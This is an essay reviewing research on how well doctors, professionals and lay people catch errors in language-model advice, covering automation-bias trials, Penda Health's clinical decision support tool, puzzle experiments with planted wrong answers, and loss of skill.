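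Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering.

Many errors in language models' output are at least this rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an evaluation of clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained hallucinations and 3.45% contained omissions. A doctor reading these summaries would see a hallucination about once in every 68 cases, so she has good reason to expect the next one to be fine. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries would still have about 147 with a hallucination.

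The effect may be smaller with chatbots than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, but a pharmacist who looks up every answer and keeps finding it correct also learns that errors are rare. The experiments also did not involve text. A person looking for a weapon knows what one looks like, while a false statement about a drug may look the same as a true one.

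One remedy is to plant errors so that they are less rare, but Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate because the operator would stop trusting it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people missing rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

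Those false alarms could matter more than the extra catches. Suppose that planted errors raise a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 70%, but also raise the share of right answers she wrongly changes from 1% to 3%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the total error rate only falls from 5.9% to 5.7%. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the total rises from 2.0% to 3.5%. A hospital that plants errors should therefore do so to measure its reviewers, and be more careful about using them to keep reviewers suspicious.

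### Better models and less careful users

If people check less as models improve, a better model might leave more errors behind. Whether it does depends on how much each changes.

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its users relax so much that the share of errors they catch falls from 50% to 10%. Uncaught errors fall from 5% to 1.8% of answers, so users are better off even though they check less carefully. But if the error rate falls only to 6%, and users relax just as much because the new model seems so much better, uncaught errors rise from 5% to 5.4%. With this loss of attention, the new model's error rate has to be below about 5.6% for uncaught errors to fall. A small improvement is therefore more dangerous than a large one if it makes users relax just as much.

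In an experiment for the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School found that people can make worse decisions with a better algorithm. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Some got recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and he told them which they had. The recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time and effort on the applications, and their decisions were less accurate.

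Dell'Acqua explains this with a model much like the one for deciding whether to check. A recruiter investigates only when she is unsure after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, which happens less often when the algorithm is more accurate. Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who investigates always gets the right answer, which overstates how much accuracy she loses by not investigating, as he more or less acknowledges. The algorithms predicted applicants' mathematical ability rather than writing fluent prose, so the size of the effect may differ for language models.

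This danger mostly applies to people who were already catching errors. The unaware user catches only 3.6% of errors, so almost all her safety has to come from the model. Even if she stopped checking altogether, a new model with an error rate below 9.6% would leave her with fewer errors than the old model did at 10%.

She could still lose by asking the model about things she used to handle better herself. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work for people who are poor at checking, because they hand over tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. A patient who used to phone her pharmacist about every new medicine, but now asks a chatbot because it has improved so much, may end up with worse advice.

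### What the model leaves out

The four steps aren't independent. People who know a subject well are usually also the ones who see that an answer needs a check, so it is a mistake to multiply averages taken from a different study for each step. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are specialists and half are unaware users, with the probabilities in the table. Together they catch 27% of errors. But if we average the two groups at each step and multiply the averages, we get 18%. The probabilities at each step also depend on the error. An absurd dose makes people suspicious and is easy to find once they look, while a wrong dose that seems plausible may go unnoticed at every step.

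Even measuring how often people notice errors in real work is hard. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate a person's chance of detecting an AI's error, separately from whether the person then corrects it, using data on clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without an AI. They get 9.3% for one clinician. But their figures imply that over 38 cases the AI alone was right 14 times and the clinician with the AI 15 times, so the estimate depends entirely on one case.

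Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a hundred answers contain nine misspelled drug names and one fatal dose. A reviewer who fixes the spellings but misses the dose catches 90% of the errors, and one who does the reverse catches only 10% but prevents more harm. False corrections also vary in harm. If a pharmacist wrongly forbids ibuprofen, the patient may have a sore back for a few more days, but if she misses a real interaction, the patient may lose kidney function. Review that adds more errors than it removes can therefore still be worthwhile if the errors it adds are mild and the ones it removes are serious.

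Finally, readers cannot find omissions by checking only what the model wrote. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A reader can look up a fabricated citation in a database, but can find a controlling case that the model left out only by redoing the research. Similarly, a pharmacist who checks every interaction that a model lists may still miss one it omitted, unless she goes through the patient's medicines herself.

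## Trials with professionals who know the subject

In the simple model, a specialist catches about half of the errors, but that figure comes from invented numbers. Researchers have tested real professionals, mostly doctors, and many followed a model's errors even though they knew the subject and knew the model could be wrong. Professionals did better when they decided first and the model then looked for their mistakes, although many still ignored good advice.

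### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could consult a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, conventional references, or both.

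Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registration, as copied on a site run by Veeva, the planned errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

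The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the problem because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got only about 62% of the other three diagnoses right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the physicians who didn't consult it, those who did got roughly half of the flawed cases right. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the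 example of the made-up specialist is fairly realistic.

The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training are still vulnerable to errors they should be able to spot. It doesn't show that the course was useless, since both groups took it and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a doctor would normally see. Doctors in practice may catch an even smaller share of errors, because people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. But a real patient can answer questions, and the consequences of a real mistake might make a doctor more careful.

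Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic-light signal and an accuracy score for each recommendation. The score averaged the output of three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

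A traffic light helps readers decide which answers to check, while a general warning leaves that decision to them. But the test probably favored the traffic light, because other models have no particular reason to repeat an error that researchers planted in one model's answer. If all the models had learned the same outdated guideline, the light might be green beside a wrong answer. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

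### Penda Health, where the model checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work, rather than the reverse. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. These officers treat everything from infant fevers to heart disease, usually without a senior doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which reviews the officers' work during the visit.

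The clinical officer examines the patient and types her notes, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions into the electronic record. Each time she leaves one of these fields, GPT-4o checks what she has entered and returns a colour. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up about a serious problem, which she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

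Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Clinicians would learn to ignore red alerts if they saw too many, so Penda set the model to show red for missing vital signs but less readily for an incomplete history. The green tick is there because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was about to appear.

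WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The alert directed her attention to the heart without giving a diagnosis, and she had the training and equipment to check whether the concern was justified.

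From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of them. The first month was a settling-in period, during which Penda was still adjusting the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors than their colleagues:

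| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be zero) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be zero) | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. That is a real improvement for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, but the panel still judged about half of the visits to have a treatment error.

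Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Since the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, this disagreement probably obscured the difference between the groups rather than creating it. The panel also saw only the written record, which is a more serious problem. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of their apparent improvement may come from recording things they would have done anyway. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

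### What happened to Penda's patients

Better records matter mainly if patients do better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second randomized trial that tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. From April to July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or was harmed by a missed diagnosis.

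Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit.

WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. But the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, and the decrease appears only after the adjustment. Adjusting was sensible because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. Readers of the news report could easily conclude that treatment failed for fewer patients in the group with the tool.

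Failures were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the tool again improved the records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians who used it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

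The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. The panel may have been biased towards advice that reads well, but even with a generous allowance for this, clinicians didn't fully act on many good warnings.

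Penda's clinicians relied too little on good advice, which is almost the opposite of what the 44 physicians did when they relied too much on bad advice. People who write about human oversight tend to worry about users relying too much on bad advice, but both problems cause errors that better use of the model would avoid.

### How the two arrangements differ

Penda's results don't show that clinicians can catch a model's errors, because that was not the clinicians' main task. They made the decisions, and the model tried to catch their errors. We can adapt the earlier formula to this arrangement. Let h be the share of the clinician's first decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the model flags, and a the share of flagged errors that she then corrects. Let w be the share of her right decisions that she changes to wrong ones because of a false alarm. Then

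errors left = h(1 − d × a) + (1 − h)w

If she ignores every alert, a and w are both zero and she makes as many errors as she would have without the tool. When a clinician is supposed to check a model's answers and does not, all of the model's errors get through. Inattention therefore does less damage at Penda, in that it leaves care no worse than before.

The clinician need not always go first. If the model makes fewer errors than she does, accepting all its answers would produce fewer errors than ignoring all its alerts. The case for Penda's arrangement is strongest where people don't yet know how accurate the model is on their own patients, because it limits the harm the model's errors can do while they find out.

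The benefits also depend on clinicians staying as careful as they would be without the model. In the first Penda study, the panel found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the model's last rating of the treatment was green, and in 68.1% where it was red. Patient-safety reports included a case in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and the tool did not suggest a better one. A clinician who reads a green rating as approval is relying on the model just as much as one who asks it for a diagnosis, and may not notice it.

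### When a person and a model beat either alone

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that recruiters did worse with a better algorithm, also led an experiment on language models, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). It involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On work that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced much better results.

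Dell'Acqua and colleagues also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. The consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, which contained details that changed the meaning of the numbers. Among consultants working without GPT-4, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. A group given a short introduction to using GPT-4 did no better than the group given only the model.

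Most of the consultants without GPT-4 solved the problem, so the others were evidently capable of solving it too. GPT-4 gave them a plausible answer before they had worked through the interviews themselves. Newer models would probably handle this task, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's products perform. But model abilities are still "jagged", meaning that a model may do well on one task and fail on another that looks equally hard. A professional therefore can't rely on her sense of what is difficult to decide which answers to check.

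*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that people who are better at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Combining the two hurt performance mainly in tasks that required a decision. It worked better when people and AI created something, such as a piece of text, but few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

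This result is discouraging for supervision, because reviewing an answer is a decision and models now outperform many of the people who review them. It is an average over experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The pharmacists who worked on written cases are an exception, since they and a language model did better together than either did alone.

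In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of the 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 and the other half had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so those who did could have gained much more by using its answers well.

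Later results are more mixed. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement in that trial as modest and suggests that doctors may benefit more if they also get AI training. This suggestion is compatible with the result for the 44 physicians, because training may help doctors use a model when it is right without helping them much when it is wrong.

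A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which the paper describes as compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the model's assessments. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot or if it mostly agreed with them. Neither case would show what they would do when it was wrong.

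### Loss of skill

Professionals can catch errors only while they keep the skill to recognize them. Bainbridge worried about this in industrial plants, and the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the video.

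The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors did without the AI. In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI in this study was an image-recognition system, not a language model, and the doctors were searching a video for growths rather than evaluating an argument. The study was also observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The drop is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and it appeared within months.

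Penda's clinicians seem to have improved, at least by one measure. The share of visits in which the model's first verdict on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study for clinicians who had the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% for those who didn't. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning. They may be right, but the clinicians may also have learned to write records that the model rates more favourably. Unlike the colonoscopy study, this one didn't measure how clinicians worked after losing the tool, which was still running.

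The clinical officers' tool may teach because they commit to a diagnosis and then hear what is wrong with it, as a student would. The endoscopists' tool may not, because it draws a box around a growth and they no longer need to find it themselves. Agweyu and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish which designs build skill and which erode it. A hospital would find a slow loss of skill hard to notice, because its doctors' work may look fine until the model is wrong or unavailable.

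### What separates the successes from the failures

Supervision looks most promising when professionals form their own judgment before they see the model's. Penda's clinicians did this, while the 44 physicians could read the model's recommendation as soon as they opened a case. None of these trials varied only the order of the two judgments, so the comparison is only suggestive. The best time to show the model's judgment appears to be after the professional has decided but before she has told anyone. Penda first considered showing alerts when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

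General expertise isn't enough, either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with about 80% otherwise. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital that only requires "a radiologist" to review the output would ignore this difference in experience. The AI was simulated and didn't write text, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots.

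Checking also takes time. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the model had responded most often. Clinics that expect a model to save time may not allow for this. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Having time does not guarantee effective checking either. The 44 physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked them up before the hearing.

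Finally, professionals need to hear about the errors they miss. During Penda's first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. An infant with low oxygen died that month after the tool recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not display reliably at the time.

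Penda then made the tool faster, appointed experienced users in each clinic as coaches, and told all the clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of alerts left unresolved fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for the clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Since Penda changed several things at once, we can't say how much of the drop came from the feedback. The clinicians who had ignored the most alerts began ignoring more again towards the end, so coaching didn't have a lasting effect on everyone.

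Without such a system, clinicians would have to learn about their errors from patients, who are a poor source. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients who got an antibiotic they didn't need may have been satisfied with it.

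## Experiments with members of the public

At Penda, a clinician can catch the model's errors before they affect the patient. A patient who asks a chatbot at home whether she can take ibuprofen has to catch them herself. Researchers have tested people in roughly this situation by giving them a problem and a chatbot, and in most of these experiments they deliberately made the chatbot give wrong answers. People usually followed the wrong answers, even on questions that many of them could have answered correctly alone.

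### Medical advice for ten scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine, Bean and colleagues studied chatbots' own mistakes rather than planted ones. They used ten clinical scenarios and asked lay people to identify the condition and choose what to do about it. Some participants had a leading language model, while others used whatever they ordinarily would. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the people with a model did worse on both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than the people without one.

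Users can score lower than the model does alone, even though copying its answer should give them the same score, because a conversation can go wrong at three points. The user may leave out a fact that matters, the model may answer poorly given what the user told it, or the user may draw the wrong conclusion from a good answer. If each step went right 85% of the time (an invented figure), only about 61% of conversations would end well.

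*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on how urgently they need care, illustrates the first problem. Suppose a patient describes a vague symptom. If she also has weakness on one side of her body, she needs emergency care. If she had skipped a meal, soon felt better and has no warning signs, brief self-care advice might be enough. The chatbot can't tell these cases apart unless she volunteers the details or it asks for them. If a researcher gives the model the full written scenario, it already has those details, so its score doesn't show whether it would have asked.

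Checking the reply doesn't help much when the user has left out relevant information. If our patient never mentions that she takes ramipril, the chatbot's general reply is reasonable for the question she asked, and other sources would confirm it. The simple model counts only errors in the chatbot's answers, so its catch rate would not include this failure.

Many people face the kind of decision that Bean and colleagues tested. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among people who use AI for this purpose, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which used questions patients had posted to doctors on the website HealthTap, concludes that lay people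 consider AI answers as valid as doctors' answers despite the AI answers' low accuracy.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

It is hard to measure how many of a chatbot's own mistakes people catch, so Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted mistakes in its answers. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

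In the first study, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation with every answer. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it.

These participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling the two apart. The comparable groups in two later studies followed wrong advice 74.6% and 80.0% of the time.

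People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

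Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 79.8% figure is an imperfect measure of this, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting. Someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

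Still, the chatbot clearly misled people who would otherwise have been right. When its advice was wrong, at most 20.2% of those who consulted it solved the puzzle, because the rest copied its answer. For overall accuracy to be 31.5%, those who didn't consult it must have been right at least 44% of the time, close to the rate for people with no chatbot. So the people who consulted it were probably about as good at puzzles as everyone else, and a little under half of them would have succeeded alone.

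This rough calculation implies that more than half of the people with the skill to catch the error missed it. They failed at one of the earlier steps in the simple model, because they didn't suspect the answer or didn't bother to work it out.

The later studies changed how much time people had to check and how much reason they had to do it. One gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other, with 450 participants, paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Shaw and Nave then combined the three studies and calculated how often people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot rejected it and solved the puzzle. This catch rate was 19.7% overall, 6.2% under time pressure, and 37.1% with payment and feedback. All three rates fall between the made-up figures for the unaware user (3.6%)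 and the specialist (51%).

Participants given payment and feedback tried harder and did better, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy at least as much as that of unpaid participants. Each participant in the later studies also had one puzzle with no chatbot available. In the payment study, accuracy on that puzzle was 42.4% for unpaid participants and 64.2% for those with payment and feedback. With wrong advice, accuracy was 30.7% and 45.5%, or about 12 and 19 percentage points lower.

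Correct advice, however, helped people in a hurry a lot. Participants who had a 30-second limit and used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit and no chatbot.

People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less affected by it. When a company relies on its users to catch errors, those who trust the product most are therefore the least likely to catch them.

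### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can't judge an answer can still admit that they don't know and ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so a language model has little to learn from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

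With no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with access to it got 9.2% right. Some people with access evidently gave up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have kept their own right answers.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The third study reminded them of this rule at every question. Its results were as follows, with the share of wrong answers worked out by subtraction:

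| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| With AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Without AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, people without the AI would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and people with it about 36 cents. Those with money at stake asked the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and rejected more of its answers. Most of them would still have done much better by leaving every question blank.

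People seem to have believed the answers they copied from the AI. Participants in another of the experiments rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it. This makes it less likely that people copied the AI just to fill in the box when no money depended on their answers.

The effect also occurs when people don't ask for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like the summaries search engines now place above their results. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it. A patient who searches the web for "ibuprofen and ramipril" may therefore be influenced by a model she never chose to consult.

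Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. The comparison is a little unfair to their participants. Few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle, and participants may assume that researchers vouch for a chatbot built into their survey. Following such an adviser isn't foolish until there is some reason to think it is wrong. But the experiment gave participants no such reason, and an ordinary chatbot conversation gives users little.

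The 9.2% figure doesn't measure how accurate people are with chatbots in general, because the researchers picked questions the model would fail. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got five of the questions right but all failed the sixth, about the vehicle that a character drives in the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone using one of these models would probably do better than someone working alone, but would probably also get one false answer among several good ones. Nobody in these experiments was given such a mix of answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

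### How careful and careless users behave

Final answers show whether people caught an error but not what they did along the way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people recruited at two universities. The participants worked with GPT-4 on one side of the screen, where they could also open a search engine. Each task called for a different kind of check:

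| Task | Planted errors | What could reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | Common sense |
| Summarize a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered details | The article itself |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices | A web search |

The researchers then looked for behaviours associated with retaining more or fewer of these errors. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

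Careful users often began by reading the task and forming some idea of what they wanted to say. When ranking items, they tended to read the chatbot's reply and then finish the list themselves, while careless users went back to it for each item. In the trip-planning task, careless users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.

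Some of these findings are nearly true by definition. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a false price and doesn't edit it will have a false price in the final answer. The finding about reading the task first is more informative, and it fits the suggestion from the trials with professionals that people do better when they form their own judgment before seeing the model's. But Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to read first, so more motivated people may simply be more likely both to read the task and to catch errors.

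Nine people in the ranking task paused, seemed to doubt the chatbot, and asked it follow-up questions, but then accepted its ranking. Questions from this group included "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to a planted claim that matches are crucial there. One participant recalled discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me".

These people were skeptical, whereas most participants in the other experiments seem not to have been. But they only put their doubts to GPT-4 itself, so they never attempted verification. The researchers had told GPT-4 to stand by its errors, and a model without that instruction might have backed down. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure would still be an unreliable test, because, as Liu and colleagues note, models sometimes retreat from what they said merely because a user challenges them.

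Carelessness may also depend as much on the task as on the person. Participant 2148 kept most of the chatbot's ranking of survival items but carefully corrected its summary of the article, when the original text was available for comparison. We would expect this if people check more when they have the means to check in front of them, though one case cannot prove it.

These patterns are tentative. The software grouped the recordings into 154 types of behaviour, of which the researchers kept 54, and only 18 of those were clearly associated with high or low overreliance. Each task also had a 15-minute limit, so some apparent carelessness may have been haste. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from a person's behaviour.

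### How far the results carry

The experiments with planted errors contain far more errors than people normally meet. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it still did slightly better overall than people without it, solving about 51% of the puzzles instead of 45.8%. If p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, and people behave as they did in the first study, then

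accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

This exceeds 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would solve 69% of the puzzles. So the study gives no reason to think that people would be better off without chatbots, but it does give a strong reason not to rely on people to catch a chatbot's mistakes. This matters most when the mistakes are rare but dangerous.

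People would probably also catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer, as happens when they search for weapons or tumours. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore overstates the total harm from errors, but may make people look better at catching them than they are.

The low stakes, by contrast, probably make these experiments underestimate how well people would check in practice. Participants risked only a small amount of money, while the patient risks her kidneys, and people did catch more errors when a few cents were at stake. It is hard to say how much more they would improve if something serious were at stake. The largest improvement came when Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback, so we can't attribute all of it to the money.

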